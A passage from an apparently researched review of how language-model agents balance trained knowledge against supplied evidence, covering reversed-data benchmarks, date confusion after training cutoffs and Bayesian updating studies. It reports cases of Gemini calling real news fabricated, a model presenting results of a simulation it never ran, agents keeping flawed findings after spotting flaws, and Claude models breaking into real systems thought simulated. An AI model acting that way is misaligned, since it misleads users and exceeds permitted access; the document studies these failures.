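A low score does not always mean that an agent believed the wrong thing. Deleting PECAM1 from a file is not evidence against it being a marker of endothelial cells. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the agent should keep its prior. The remaining data may also show that the other three genes mark other cell types, which would make it sound to choose PECAM1 by elimination.

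The agents erred mostly in what they reported. The Claude agents said that the data were insufficient to answer the question in only 35% of runs with withdrawn evidence. The multiple-choice format was partly responsible. When Zhang and Li added an option for insufficient data, the Claude agents chose it in 57% of runs with withdrawn evidence and never with the original data.

Reversed data are harder to judge because someone had tampered with the files. In the data for one question, Zhang and Li moved the activity of RHO, the gene for the light-sensitive protein rhodopsin, from the retina's rod cells to its cones. Sonnet wrote that "the RHO column looks mis-annotated" and correctly answered rods. A mislabelled column is a far more likely explanation than a mistake by biologists about rhodopsin, just as trickery was more likely than telepathy in Gloria Stewart's card-guessing.

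The wording of the questions matters too. The hamstring question is about which marker "was used", and altering the data afterwards cannot change which marker the original researchers used. An agent would have served a user best by answering PECAM1 and reporting that the file contradicted that answer, but this response would have failed the third condition.

This defence does not cover most of the runs where the agent kept the original answer, because in them it never mentioned a conflict. Agents were also only slightly more willing to follow reversals that looked biologically ordinary, such as a change in the proportions of different cell types (67%, compared with 61% overall). Agents with good priors would have resisted mainly the reversals of textbook facts. Yet the Claude agents followed the data in five of nine runs when it moved rhodopsin to the cones, and in only one of nine when it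 changed which gene becomes more active in deep tooth decay, which is much less settled. This is the opposite of what good priors should produce, though two questions can't establish a pattern.

The agents did express some doubt when they had to state whether the data supported their answer. After a reversal, they claimed full support in 84% of the runs that followed the data and in 13% of those that kept the old answer. A user who reads only the answer won't see this difference, and the benchmark's score doesn't reflect it. Because the benchmark still uses the original answer key, nearly nine times out of ten a run that followed the reversed data scored lower than one that didn't. Two language models acting as graders, also given the original key, preferred the run that ignored the data just as often. Telling them to grade whether the agent's analysis supported its answer mostly corrected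 this.

### Hiding the gene names

Agents might keep an old answer because they know it too well or because they cannot analyse the new data. To separate these explanations, Zhang and Li replaced every gene name in ten questions and their data with a meaningless code. The measurements stayed the same, but the agents could no longer recognise the genes.

| Claude agents, ten gene questions | Real names | Coded names |
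|---|---|---|
| Correct without data | 87% | 27% |
| Correct with data | 94% | 91% |
| Followed reversed data | 58% | 93% |
| Evidence-grounded accuracy | 39% | 69% |

The agents were now close to guessing without data but almost as accurate as before with it, so they had been able to do the analysis all along. The two GPT models changed in the same way, following reversed data in about 90% of runs, up from 53%.

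This is good evidence that recognising the genes kept the agents from following the data, although the names may have provided other cues. However, agents followed reversed data more often when they had known the answer without data (62% of runs) than when they hadn't (57%), the opposite of what we would expect if knowledge were the whole explanation. That comparison mixes easy and hard questions, while the renaming experiment changes only the names, so the experiment deserves more weight.

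Zhang and Li also tested four problems with synthetic genetic data, where the agents had little to remember. When the data were reversed, the Claude agents' answers shifted correctly 53% of the time, about as often as two runs on identical data agreed (47%). The agents seldom got the right number, so it was their analysis that limited them here.

The study is small because Zhang and Li had to build and check each altered dataset by hand. A single statistic could decide only 22 of the benchmark's 193 questions, and they dropped four because the original data did not support the official answer, leaving 18. The 59% for Opus has an interval from 39% to 80%. All 18 questions have published answers that a model may have learned. The experiment therefore shows that an agent can keep a familiar answer despite contrary data, but we can't infer from it how often an agent would dismiss a real discovery.

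### News from after the training cutoff

A model's knowledge ends at its training cutoff, the date of the latest text it learned from. Developers release the model months later, and people may use it for years. If the model infers today's date from its training text, it will pick a date near the cutoff, the latest period the text describes. Genuine documents from after that date then seem to come from the future, and the obvious explanation is that somebody made them up. That inference would be reasonable if the model had the date right, so the mistake is in its prior about the date.

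In November 2025, Google's Gemini 3 dismissed correct evidence of the date. Its training data ran only through 2024, according to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tested the model the day before its release and told it the date. Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’* (2025) reports that the model insisted it was still 2024 and accused Karpathy of trying to trick it. When he showed it news articles, images and screenshots of search results, it called them fabrications and pointed out supposed signs that an AI had made them. Karpathy had forgotten to turn on the model's search tool. With search on, the model checked the headlines, accepted the date and apologised.

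Some distrust of screenshots is sensible, since a user can forge them more easily than a search tool's results. But suppose the model had started with even odds on 2024 and 2025, and had assumed that one user in 50 would forge a set of articles dated 2025. The articles would then have had a likelihood ratio of about 50, and the model should have been 98% sure that the year was 2025. Even odds would also have far overstated the chance that it was 2024, because the public could not use Gemini 3 until late 2025.

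ChatGPT made a related mistake on January 3, 2026, when US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Wired asked the free default versions of several chatbots that morning why this had happened, according to a passage quoted in Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*. ChatGPT answered, "That didn't happen." It then blamed the confusion on sensational headlines and social media misinformation, according to Marcus's *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*. Claude and Google's chatbot got the news right.

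Wired attributed the error to ChatGPT's September 2024 training cutoff. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) concludes instead that ChatGPT failed because it didn't search the web the first time. When CJR's researchers asked the same question two days later, ChatGPT searched and answered correctly, and OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in between. Perplexity, a search service that also denied the capture, told Wired that its system had flagged the question as likely fraud and therefore used less computing power on the answer.

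A search would have prevented the error, but the lack of one doesn't explain why ChatGPT denied the capture when it had no information about it. Without searching, ChatGPT should have said that it couldn't know. It should also have taken the question as evidence, since people seldom ask why a president was captured unless they have heard that he was.

Searching does not always solve the problem either. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* describes using Gemini 3 to edit a newsletter about recent events in AI. The model's instructions gave the correct date, November 18, 2025, but its displayed reasoning treated the newsletter as "a purely fictional scenario" and GPT-5 as an invention. In another conversation, when asked to find recent news, it reasoned that Gemini 3 did not exist. In February 2026, with search turned on, its reasoning still described real search results as simulated,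 although its final answers were usually reasonable. This mismatch suggests that a model can report new facts correctly without accepting them as facts.

AI agents can cause harm when they mistake real systems for simulated ones. Anthropic (2026) reports in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* that Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests they had been told were simulations, after discounting evidence that the systems were real.

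### Whether reasoning strengthens a prior

These cases involve particular facts. A more general test is whether a model's beliefs tend to move in a predictable direction.

Suppose a reasoner gives a claim a 60% chance of being true and is about to see a test that comes out positive 80% of the time if the claim is true and 20% of the time if it is false. A positive result, which the reasoner should expect 56% of the time, would raise the 60% to 86%, and a negative one would lower it to 27%. The average of these two posteriors, weighted by the probability of each result, is 60%, the same as the prior. Statisticians call this the *martingale property*. It implies that a reasoner who expects the test to raise their confidence on average should already be more confident.

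He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turn it into a measurement. They record a model's belief before and after a step of reasoning on many questions and fit a line:

change in belief = M × starting belief + constant + error

The slope, M, is the Martingale Score, and for an ideal reasoner it averages zero. If it is positive, high beliefs tend to rise relative to low ones, which He and colleagues call *belief entrenchment*. With M at 0.1, a gap between beliefs of 80% and 20% would grow by an average of six percentage points in one step. A negative score means that high beliefs tend to fall relative to low ones.

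The study tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on forecasting questions, contested opinions from an online forum, and decisions about whether to accept academic papers. Another model read the reasoning and estimated the tested model's belief at each step. When the models reasoned step by step on their own, 51 of 54 combinations of model, subject and instructions had positive scores. The average score was 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for papers and 0.103 for opinions. Telling the models to think critically made almost no difference overall.

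On the forecasting questions, scores further from zero went with less accurate predictions, which suggests that the reasoning was at fault. A positive score alone would not show this, because a model that starts at 60% on claims that are true 75% of the time should predictably move upwards if it reasons well. A more important limit, which He and colleagues acknowledge, is that they studied how models reason internally and left the response to new external evidence for later work. Their result is about models whose own reasoning moves them further towards a view they already hold, and a research agent that keeps receiving data could behave differently.

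Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, did supply new data, and found the opposite. Five newer models, including GPT-5.4, searched for the best protein, catalyst or set of reaction conditions by choosing experiments in batches and seeing the results of each batch. A judge model read 13,484 passages of their reasoning and estimated which options each model favoured at each stage. On every dataset that allowed this analysis, all the models shifted their preferences more than the data warranted. Most of the shift came after the first batch, when the models appeared to abandon much of what they had believed at the start.

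Akke and colleagues also found an error in the Martingale Score. If a judge misreads a starting belief of 50% as 60%, an accurate second reading will look like a drop. Such mistakes push the slope below zero and make even a perfect reasoner seem to overreact. Akke and colleagues corrected for this and still found overreaction. The error can't explain the entrenchment that He and colleagues found, because it would have lowered their scores.

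They conclude that entrenchment is ruled out in the settings they studied. That may be slightly too strong, because the test cannot fully distinguish a bad prior from bad updating. If a model starts out too sure about which chemicals will work, the data will predictably make it less sure, and correct updating will look like overreaction. The large shift after the first batch fits that explanation, though the measurements also indicated overreaction at every later step.

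Some fixed preferences also persisted. Across 750 selections, GPT-5.4 and another model, Qwen3.5, consistently avoided the chemical that was the best choice for one reaction. An agent that decides which experiments to run can keep a mistaken prior without dismissing any evidence, by never running the experiments that would correct it.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because one examined reasoning without new data and the other examined responses to data. The conflict between Akke and Zhang is harder to explain, since both gave agents scientific data to learn from. The most likely explanation is that the agents' priors differed in strength. Zhang and Li's agents could answer 83% of the questions from memory. In the chemistry experiments, replacing chemical names with generic labels usually changed performance little, so the models were probably not recalling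 the answers. An agent may overreact to new data when it has only a hunch and resist the data when it recognises a published fact. The renaming experiment supports this, but nobody has varied the strength of the prior while measuring both errors in the same task.

### Evidence against an agent's own conclusion

Agents can also reject a false belief that someone else supplies. Eulig (2026), in *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, had AI agents use a physics simulation to find a way to tell muons from electrons by the light they produce in ice. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.6 received background notes containing the false claim that electrons produce a larger share of their light in the first instant than muons do. All five measured the share, found it was about twice as large for muons at the distances where the signal was clear, and said the notes were wrong. Two agents running Gemini models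 did the same.

Seven out of seven is encouraging, but the true rate could be as low as about 60%. The task was also easier than Zhang and Li's. The false claim came from the prompt, so the models may never have believed it, and they were instructed to measure the quantity it was about.

One of the five then defended a conclusion that its own data contradicted. It chose the spread of the light's arrival times as the best way to tell the particles apart, and explained that a muon's path alone would spread the light over 10 to 15 nanoseconds. At the shortest distance, though, it measured a spread of 6.73 nanoseconds for muons, barely more than for electrons. It had rejected a mistake in the notes, but evidently did not check its own explanation.

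*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) documents a case in which an agent noticed contrary evidence and explained it away. The agent, running DeepSeek V4 Pro, was testing whether a model could recognise slipping with more than 85% accuracy, using data it had generated. No model passed 85%, so it declared the hypothesis refuted. In its report, the agent called it "plausible" that its artificial data was harder than real data, but dismissed the possibility with three arguments that did not address the data's difficulty. An earlier version of its dataset, with larger slips, had produced 100% accuracy, which was strong evidence that the difficulty of the data had decided the result.

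Fei and colleagues label this confirmation bias. The agent was defending a belief it had formed during the task, so a system with no strong prior about a subject can still give too much weight to its first result.

Fei and colleagues examined 800 research runs by eight combinations of model and agent software. In 60.8% of runs, the agent acknowledged contrary evidence in its analysis but ignored it in its conclusions. In 82.5%, it identified a serious flaw while reviewing its work and submitted the report without fixing it. An AI judge assigned these labels and agreed fairly well with human experts on a sample of 50 runs, but they do not report the agreement for each label, so the percentages are approximate. Limits on time and computing may have kept some agents from fixing the flaws they found.

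Some of the repairs would have taken very little time. One agent reported that a simple model predicted a building's heating and cooling demand 22.4% better than a neural network. In its own review, the agent noted that the network had almost certainly failed to train and called the headline finding "uninterpretable". It could have retrained the network or added a basic comparison with a single line of code. It did neither, and left the 22.4% figure in the opening of the abstract.

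## Why do both errors occur, and can models update correctly?

An agent seems to give its prior too little weight when it accepts a trial of bowling balls, and too much when it ignores reversed data. In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, Kawada and Kellis (2026) propose one equation for how a model combines its prior with new evidence. They tested it in more than ten million trials on twelve open-weight models.

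### A prior that counts for too little

final log-odds = w × prior log-odds + push

Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, so adding log-odds is equivalent to multiplying odds. The push is how far the new evidence moves the model towards a proposed answer. The *prior weight*, w, is how much the model's prior still counts. Under Bayes' rule, w is 1 and the push is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. If w is below 1, the model shrinks its prior towards even odds before adding the evidence.

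To measure w, they gave nine models multi-step sums and recorded the probability each model gave to several possible answers. They then asked again, with a user or a tool proposing one of those answers. Suppose one wrong answer starts with a tenth of the odds of another. A Bayesian who hears each one proposed by an equally convincing source should still end with a tenfold gap between their odds. The measured weights, between 0.20 and 0.65, would shrink that gap to between 1.6-fold and 4.5-fold.

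The table applies those weights to a model that assigns homeopathy a prior of 1 in 10,000 and a positive trial a likelihood ratio of 16.

| Prior weight (w) | Prior odds after weighting | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (Bayes' rule) | 1:9,999 | 0.16% |
| 0.65 | about 1:400 | 3.9% |
| 0.4 | about 1:40 | 29% |
| 0.20 | about 1:6 | 72% |

In the last row, one ordinary trial raises the model's probability that homeopathy works above 50%, even though the model has estimated the strength of the trial correctly. This is only an illustration, because Kawada and Kellis tested problems with exact answers, not medical claims. But every weight they measured was below 1, including those for logic and physics problems.

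The weight was lower still when the answer came from a tool (0.00 to 0.44) than when it came from a user (0.30 to 0.85). Trusting a calculator more than a user is sensible, but that trust should make the new answer count as stronger evidence. It shouldn't lower the weight on the model's earlier reasons, which don't become worse because a calculator gives a different answer. Users can also easily make a false claim that an answer came from a calculator. Those who wrote "my calculator showed" a wrong answer persuaded models more often than those who wrote "I believe the answer is", typically by about 18 percentage points.

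The discount compounds when a model reads several messages. If each message shrinks the weight of the model's earlier beliefs, a weight of 0.4 leaves the original prior with a weight of only 0.16 after two messages. Later messages also count for more than earlier ones, whereas the order of independent evidence does not affect a Bayesian's conclusion. Kawada and Kellis found this effect when they showed models two messages in both orders. It may be one reason why the agents tested by Zhu and colleagues were most likely to adopt a false document they saw just before writing.

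A low prior weight can explain credulity but not dismissal, which occurs when new evidence shifts a model's belief too little. In the arithmetic tests, someone had stated the answer outright, and this shifted the model's belief as much as evidence with a likelihood ratio of at least about 1,100. Zhang and Li's reversed datasets did not state an answer, so the agent had to analyse them before they could affect its belief. An agent that recognises PECAM1 can settle on its answer before doing that analysis. That probably accounts for much of the difference, but Kawada and Kellis did not measure how much a model's belief shifts in response to data it has to analyse for itself.

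### Mistakes the model was already inclined to make

In one example, a calculator reports that 4 × 28 + 15 is 137, when the correct answer is 127. Whether a model accepts 137 depends heavily on whether the model tends to make the same mistake.

Kawada and Kellis sampled each model's unaided answers to find its most common mistake on each question. They then proposed either that mistake or another wrong answer about as far from the truth. Gemma-4-31B accepted its own usual mistake 65% of the time and the other wrong answers 6% of the time. All nine models accepted their usual mistakes more often. Depending on the model, the usual mistake was already ahead of the correct answer on 77% to 96% of these questions, so the outside suggestion mostly confirmed the answer the model would have given anyway.

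A Bayesian would also accept an answer more readily if it already seemed likely. Whether that causes problems depends on what kind of errors the source makes. Suppose a calculator is right 99% of the time and its errors are spread evenly over 1,000 numbers. If it reports 137, the likelihood ratio for 137 against 127 is 0.99 / 0.00001, or 99,000. The ratio is high for the same reason that Price could trust the newspaper's lottery number. Now suppose the source is another language model that is also right 99% of the time, but half of its errors on this question are 137. The ratio is then 0.99 / 0.005, or 198. A model that gives the second report as much weight as the first overstates its likelihood ratio by a factor of 500.

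Research agents often consult other models, which may have learned the same misconceptions as the agent from much the same text. When they have, their agreement is especially weak evidence, but the agent finds it especially persuasive because it matches what the agent already believes.

A wrong suggestion can also help. Showing models a wrong answer close to the right one raised their accuracy from 0.4% to 15.6% on sums they almost never solved alone, but lowered it from 100% to 41% on sums they always solved alone. How much a model should defer to a source therefore depends on how well it would do by itself, so no fixed level of trust is right for every question.

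### Using answers they had judged wrong

Checking an answer is often much easier than finding one. In one set of logic puzzles, models had to mark each item in a list as true or false so that every rule was satisfied. Finding a solution is hard, but checking one only requires going through the rules. When Kawada and Kellis proposed solutions that broke at least one rule, each of the twelve models adopted them in 93% to 100% of trials, even though most puzzles had several correct solutions.

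In separate trials where the models only had to judge the same false solutions, eleven of the twelve rejected at least 90% of them when they could work through the problem first. Yet when solving the puzzles, the models adopted 93% to 100% of the solutions they had rejected. For Qwen3-32B, which had rejected every false solution, the figure was 100%.

The two tasks were in separate conversations, so this doesn't show that a model called a solution wrong and then used it in the same reply. Most models probably never checked. When they had to give a one-word verdict, ten of the twelve did no better than chance at telling good solutions from bad ones. On science problems where they could write out their working, ten of the twelve typically used no more than 33 of the 4,096 available tokens (words or parts of words). Gemma-4-31B wrote more. It adopted wrong answers 93% of the time when it had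 to answer at once, 45% in the third of attempts with the least working, and 21% in the third with the most.

A missing check may not be the whole explanation, because a model can contain the information that an answer is wrong without using it. In Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers could tell from the model's internal activity whether a proposed answer had the right last digit, but strengthening or weakening that signal did not change the model's answers. The same intervention did change the answers of a small Gemma model.

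### Why studies disagree about context and memory

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) starts from two studies that reached opposite conclusions about whether models favour what they learned in training or what they are given to read. Longpre and colleagues (2021) found that models kept their trained answer about 47% of the time when a passage contradicted it. Xie and colleagues (2024) found that models followed the contradicting passage about 96% of the time. Longpre's team swapped one name for another in existing passages, so the other details still fitted the original name. Xie's team used fluent passages written to support the false answer.

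Jeripity Venkata argues that such studies mix three situations, or regimes. In the first, the model receives a document with the question, and the quality of the document matters most. In the second, the model's own answer is also explicitly considered, and how well the model has learned the fact matters most. In the third, the instructions specify which source to use. The experiment tested this on factual questions, such as who directed a film, with a one-sentence false document. The table shows how often each model gave the document's answer.

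| Situation | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 4 Maverick | DeepSeek V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document shown with the question | 98% | 99% | 98% | 85% | 96% |
| Model answers first, then sees the document | 84% | 85% | 96% | 73% | 53% |
| Told to use only the document | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Told to use its own knowledge | 6% | 8% | 12% | 51% | 71% |

When Claude had answered first, it switched to the document's answer for 95% of obscure facts and 72% of famous ones. Switching more often for obscure facts is reasonable. Without a document, the five models got only 40% to 62% of the questions right, so their memory of an obscure film deserved little confidence. The behavior in the first row is harder to defend, because most of the models followed the bare sentence almost as readily for famous facts as for obscure ones.

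The gap between the first two rows is also hard to justify. A model's own earlier answer is not new evidence, so writing it down should not make the document less convincing. The second prompt also included a notice that a new source disagreed, but that is no reason to trust the source less.

The instructions had the largest effect and probably explain part of the contrast between credulity and dismissal. The MedCounterFact questions are worded almost like an instruction to use only the documents, while a model could reasonably take Zhang and Li's questions about published studies as a request for what it knows. The explanation of the two older studies is less certain because Jeripity Venkata compared their methods but did not test well-written passages against passages with swapped names.

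The wording of a claim also affects whether models accept it. Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, expressed 3,462 false claims in 19 ways and showed them to 18 models with up to about 30 billion parameters. Sensibly, appeals to authority were among the most persuasive wordings and "My brother believes" was among the least. But commands such as "Remember that London is the capital of France" and talking to the model as if to a small child were also among the most persuasive, though neither provides any evidence. Larger models followed the false claims less often on average.

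### The same answer with different resistance

Two equal probability estimates can require very different updates after the same new data. Suppose you start with no idea how often a coin lands heads. Your estimate that the next toss will be heads should be 50% after one head in two tosses, and also after 20 heads in 40. If the next toss is a head, your estimate should rise to 60% in the first case but only to 51% in the second.

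In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) distinguish a belief's *content*, which is the current estimate, from its *evidence weight*, which is how many new observations the belief counts for. They showed each of six models 64 coin tosses, both as a full list and as a summary with the same evidence, such as "32 heads and 32 tails". They picked cases where the model gave almost the same estimate after either version, then added the same 16 new tosses. In four models, the estimate moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far after the summary as after the list. In a fifth model, it moved 2.5 times as far after the list. Only Qwen3-32B responded to the new tosses similarly after both versions, and that result depended on how the question was worded.

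The nine models weighed the 64 tosses as if there were between 20 and 53 of them when they were presented as a list, and between 9 and 151 when they were summarized. The largest model, with 397 billion parameters, was no closer to 64 than the smallest, with 8 billion. Li and colleagues propose that the models keep no running count of their evidence and instead estimate its strength again from the text each time.

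When three of the models reasoned before answering, they wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and answered from the total. The 64 tosses then carried the weight of 58 to 67 tosses, whether they were listed or summarized. If a model miscounted, it answered from the wrong total. Among commercial models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 counted both the list and the summary as about 64 tosses, while GPT-6 Sol gave the summary only 55% to 73% of the weight it gave the list.

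Agents on long tasks often replace what they have read with a summary to save space. A note such as "the trials favour the drug" keeps the conclusion but omits the number of trials, so the agent can't tell how much the next trial should change its confidence. Li and colleagues' results suggest that even recording the exact numbers may not be enough unless the model calculates with them.

### Doing the calculation when the inputs are known

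Many of these failures occurred when models answered without much reasoning. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested whether models can apply Bayes' rule when given everything they need. They invented proteins and names for them so that the models' knowledge from training could not interfere. They then told each model the prior for every protein, the probability of each measurement for each protein, and the results of some experiments.

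In one example, four proteins each start with a probability of 25%. The first measurement is 29 times as probable for Xylocorein as for Nebulase, and nearly impossible for the other two. Xylocorein should therefore rise to 96.7%. Without reasoning, Gemma-4-31B gave it 64.3%, as if the likelihood ratio had been 1.8. With reasoning, it gave 96.7%.

The full test had eight proteins and up to six experiments, which the model chose one at a time. Without reasoning, none of the five models updated accurately, and by the end they gave the true protein a probability more than 30 percentage points below that of an ideal Bayesian. With reasoning, the three newer models came very close to the exact posteriors, and Gemma-4-31B identified proteins as well as the ideal Bayesian did. The remaining mistakes were mostly arithmetic errors.

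A harder version of the problem has no exact formula and requires a computer simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the need for a simulation without help, but when it could not run code, it reported results from a simulation it had never run. It gave one protein a probability of 85% when the correct figure was about 26%. When told not to simulate, it gave two proteins a probability of zero when they should have had 16% and 26%. By Cromwell's rule, no later experiment could have raised those probabilities. Once it could run code, it wrote a correct simulation and came within about two percentage points of the right answer for every protein.

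So current models can do the mathematics, and a failure to calculate is fixable. But a research agent has to estimate the probability that homeopathy works and the chance that a trial has a hidden flaw. Once it has those two numbers, the calculation takes a few lines, but even a correct calculation will give a bad answer if the chance of a flaw is badly estimated.

The estimates may also change from one conversation to the next. Filbry and colleagues asked models for the probabilities of related events, such as a film scoring at least 95% on a review site and the same film scoring at least 90%. The second can't be less probable than the first. When the questions were asked in separate conversations, almost every model broke rules like this one in more than half of the tests. Within a single conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke them in 10% of tests and Gemma-4-31B in one of 30. An agent that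 sets its prior in one session and updates in another may therefore start the update from a different prior than the one it set.

### Learning from a Bayesian's guesses

Training can make updating more automatic. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) tested models on recommending flights to simulated users with hidden preferences about price, duration, stops and departure time. In each of five rounds, the model picked one of three flights and was then told which one the user wanted. After five rounds, a program using Bayes' rule chose correctly 81% of the time. An untrained 9-billion-parameter Gemma model chose correctly 37% of the time, which was barely better than guessing and no improvement on its accuracy after the first round.

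The team then trained one copy of the model on the correct choices and another on the Bayesian program's guesses, many of which were wrong. The first copy reached 61% and the second reached 76%. This is probably because the evidence in early rounds wasn't enough to work out the correct choice, so copying that choice teaches a model to be more certain than it should be, while the guesses show what a reasoner should conclude at each stage. The skill also carried over to recommending hotels and shopping for real products.

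*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) examined the internals of the two trained Gemma models. The model trained on guesses made the same choice as the Bayesian program 84% of the time, and the model trained on correct answers did so 69% of the time. Both contained information about the user's preferences, but the model trained on correct answers used less of it, much as Llama did with the last digit.

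Inferring flight preferences is very different from judging an implausible therapy. The Bayesian program started by treating every set of preferences as equally likely, so these experiments provide little evidence about whether such training would help a model keep a prior of 1 in 10,000 when it should.

### Tests that reward opposite behaviour

Mo and colleagues count it as a failure when a model follows doctored trial reports, while Zhang and Li count it as a failure when an agent doesn't follow doctored data. A model could therefore do well on one of these tests without judging the evidence. One that always followed the supplied evidence would fail the first test completely and follow every reversal in the second, and one that always answered from memory would do the opposite.

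Some of the doctored material should look more suspicious than the rest. Mo and colleagues labelled some treatments as toxic doses, so readers had a warning in the text, while some of Zhang and Li's reversals looked like ordinary biology. But moving rhodopsin to the wrong cells is also suspicious, and in that case the agent that followed the data was credited.

A high score on one test may therefore reflect only a general habit of deferring or resisting. Du and colleagues partly avoid this problem by reporting how often models accept a claim, without scoring acceptance as right or wrong. Kawada and Kellis record separately how often a model adopts correct and incorrect suggestions, so their results would show if a model adopted 90% of both. These habits are also easy to change. Changing the instruction reduced how often GPT-5.5 followed a false document from 100% to 6%, so a developer could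 probably raise a model's score on either kind of test without making it better at telling good evidence from bad.

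## What rule should a research agent follow?

Changing a model's instructions can make it follow a document or ignore it, so developers have to decide which rule an agent should use. An agent could follow the evidence it receives, trust what it learned in training, combine the two using Bayes' rule, or report both and leave the judgment to the user.

### Four policies

Following the supplied evidence works best when the model knows little about the subject and the sources are good, as with a company's own sales records. It fails when a source is wrong and the model could have known that. In May 2024 a search engine advised people to add glue to pizza sauce and eat one rock a day. Pham Van and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, trace the advice to a forum joke and a satirical article, which the search engine's language model had repeated accurately.

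Trusting knowledge from training works best on long-settled facts, especially when someone may have planted false documents. An agent with this policy would probably not have recommended glue. But it would also miss new discoveries and recent news, so there would be little point in letting it search.

An agent that uses Bayes' rule can reject a weak trial of an implausible remedy and still accept a strong one. But it needs a prior and a likelihood ratio, and it often has to guess both. Multiplying the two guesses gives a number that looks like a measurement, and a user who reads "0.16%" may not realise that the prior behind it could be wrong by a factor of ten.

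Reporting both sides suits users who know something the agent doesn't, such as a chemist who has worked with the team behind a trial. Most users don't have that kind of knowledge. The readers who learned that a telepathic weight-loss therapy had one positive study and no scientific basis still gave it about an even chance of working.

An agent can also estimate its own probability and show it to the user along with the evidence and the prior. This is probably the best general policy, because any rule that treats all sources alike will do badly in some cases.

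### Why every fixed rule loses somewhere

Pham Van and Tran give a system 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. A model whose memory is right on 60% of questions averages 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points per question if it always answers from memory. If it always follows the document, its average depends on what share of the documents are right.

| Share of documents that are right | Always follow the document | Always answer from memory | Use the better rule for that share |
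|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

If π is the share of documents that are right, the score of any fixed rule is a straight line on a graph:

score = π × (score when the document is right) + (1 − π) × (score when it is wrong)

Someone who knows π can use whichever rule scores highest at that value. The best attainable score therefore follows the highest line at each π, which traces a curve that bends upward. A fixed rule can match the best score at one value of π and fall well below it at another.

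This is also true of an agent that inspects each document closely but applies the same standard everywhere. A standard strict enough for a web full of planted documents will reject too much in a well-kept library. The proof assumes that only the share of wrong documents changes and that they look the same everywhere, which would no longer hold if spammers learned to imitate journal articles.

The scoring also determines when to answer. If an answer has probability q of being right, giving it scores q − (1 − q), or 2q − 1, on average. The agent should therefore give its most probable answer if q is above 50% and decline otherwise. This threshold assumes that a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains. If it loses nine times as many, the threshold rises to 90%. A research agent can often do better than decline by reporting the probability and letting the user choose the threshold.

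### Why the size of a disagreement doesn't help

It might be possible to avoid estimating π by measuring how much the document conflicts with the model's own predictions. A method called AdaCAD does this by comparing the model's next-word probabilities with and without the document. The more they differ, the more it shifts the answer towards the document.

AdaCAD's push toward the document helps only if large disagreements tend to mean that the document is right. When Pham Van and Tran gave a Llama model false documents, the average push was 0.375 when the model's memory was right and 0.367 when it wasn't, so the size of the disagreement was almost no evidence of whether the memory was right (a likelihood ratio of about 1). In 267 cases where the memory was right and the document wrong, the model answered wrongly 70% of the time with AdaCAD and 20% of the time when reading the document normally.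 With correct documents, AdaCAD scored higher than any other method.

If two thermometers differ by 20 degrees, putting one of them in ice water would help show which is broken, but the gap alone doesn't. An agent likewise has to assess separately how reliable its memory is on this question and how reliable the source is. An implausible claim can still count against a document if the agent has a good reason for its low prior.

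### How much a good prior helps

Pham Van and Tran tested their own system on 675 questions about facts in Wikidata, an open database. Each question came with four versions of the supporting facts. One version was correct, one lacked a key fact, one replaced that fact with a false one, and one contained both the true fact and the false one.

Before answering, the model writes notes on what it knows about the supplied facts, six times over. A note that turns up in all six runs probably reflects knowledge, while one that turns up once is more like a guess. A small trained network gives each note a confidence. The model then states what the facts say and what it knows, and a classifier estimates how probable each candidate answer is. Finally, the user supplies π, and the system adjusts the answers that came from the documents:

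adjusted odds = original odds × (odds for the new π / odds for the π used in training)

For example, 25% of the documents in the classifier's training data were right (π = 25%). If the classifier gives a document's answer a 40% chance of being right, and the user says that 75% of the documents are right, that chance rises to 86%.

Each system's score was its percentage of right answers minus its percentage of wrong ones. With Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, the new system scored 45.3 and the best existing method scored 29.4. With Llama-3.1-8B, the scores were 35.0 and 27.5. Much of the gain came from the notes. When a false fact contradicted Qwen's stored knowledge, Qwen answered correctly 8% of the time as a plain reader and 67% of the time with notes.

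These scores are probably higher than the system would get in practice, because the team developed it on the same kind of question and gave it the true share of correct documents. They also ran it on ClashEval, a separate test in which 89% of the documents contained altered facts, and the Llama version scored −29.1. A method that ignored the documents scored −9.5, partly because it declined to answer 62% of the questions. The system used an assumed share of 25% correct documents, when the true share was only about 11%. Its classifier was also badly calibrated, giving an average probability of 49% to answers that were right 18% of the time.

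The gains disappeared when the model had little relevant knowledge. On yes/no questions about housing law, where Qwen's own answers were wrong 60% of the time, the system scored 2.0, compared with 11.4 for simply reading the documents. The gains also disappeared as the share of correct documents approached 100%, because following the documents was already the best rule.

Because π is an average over many questions, a research agent also needs a prior for the particular claim.

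### Agents that update as they work

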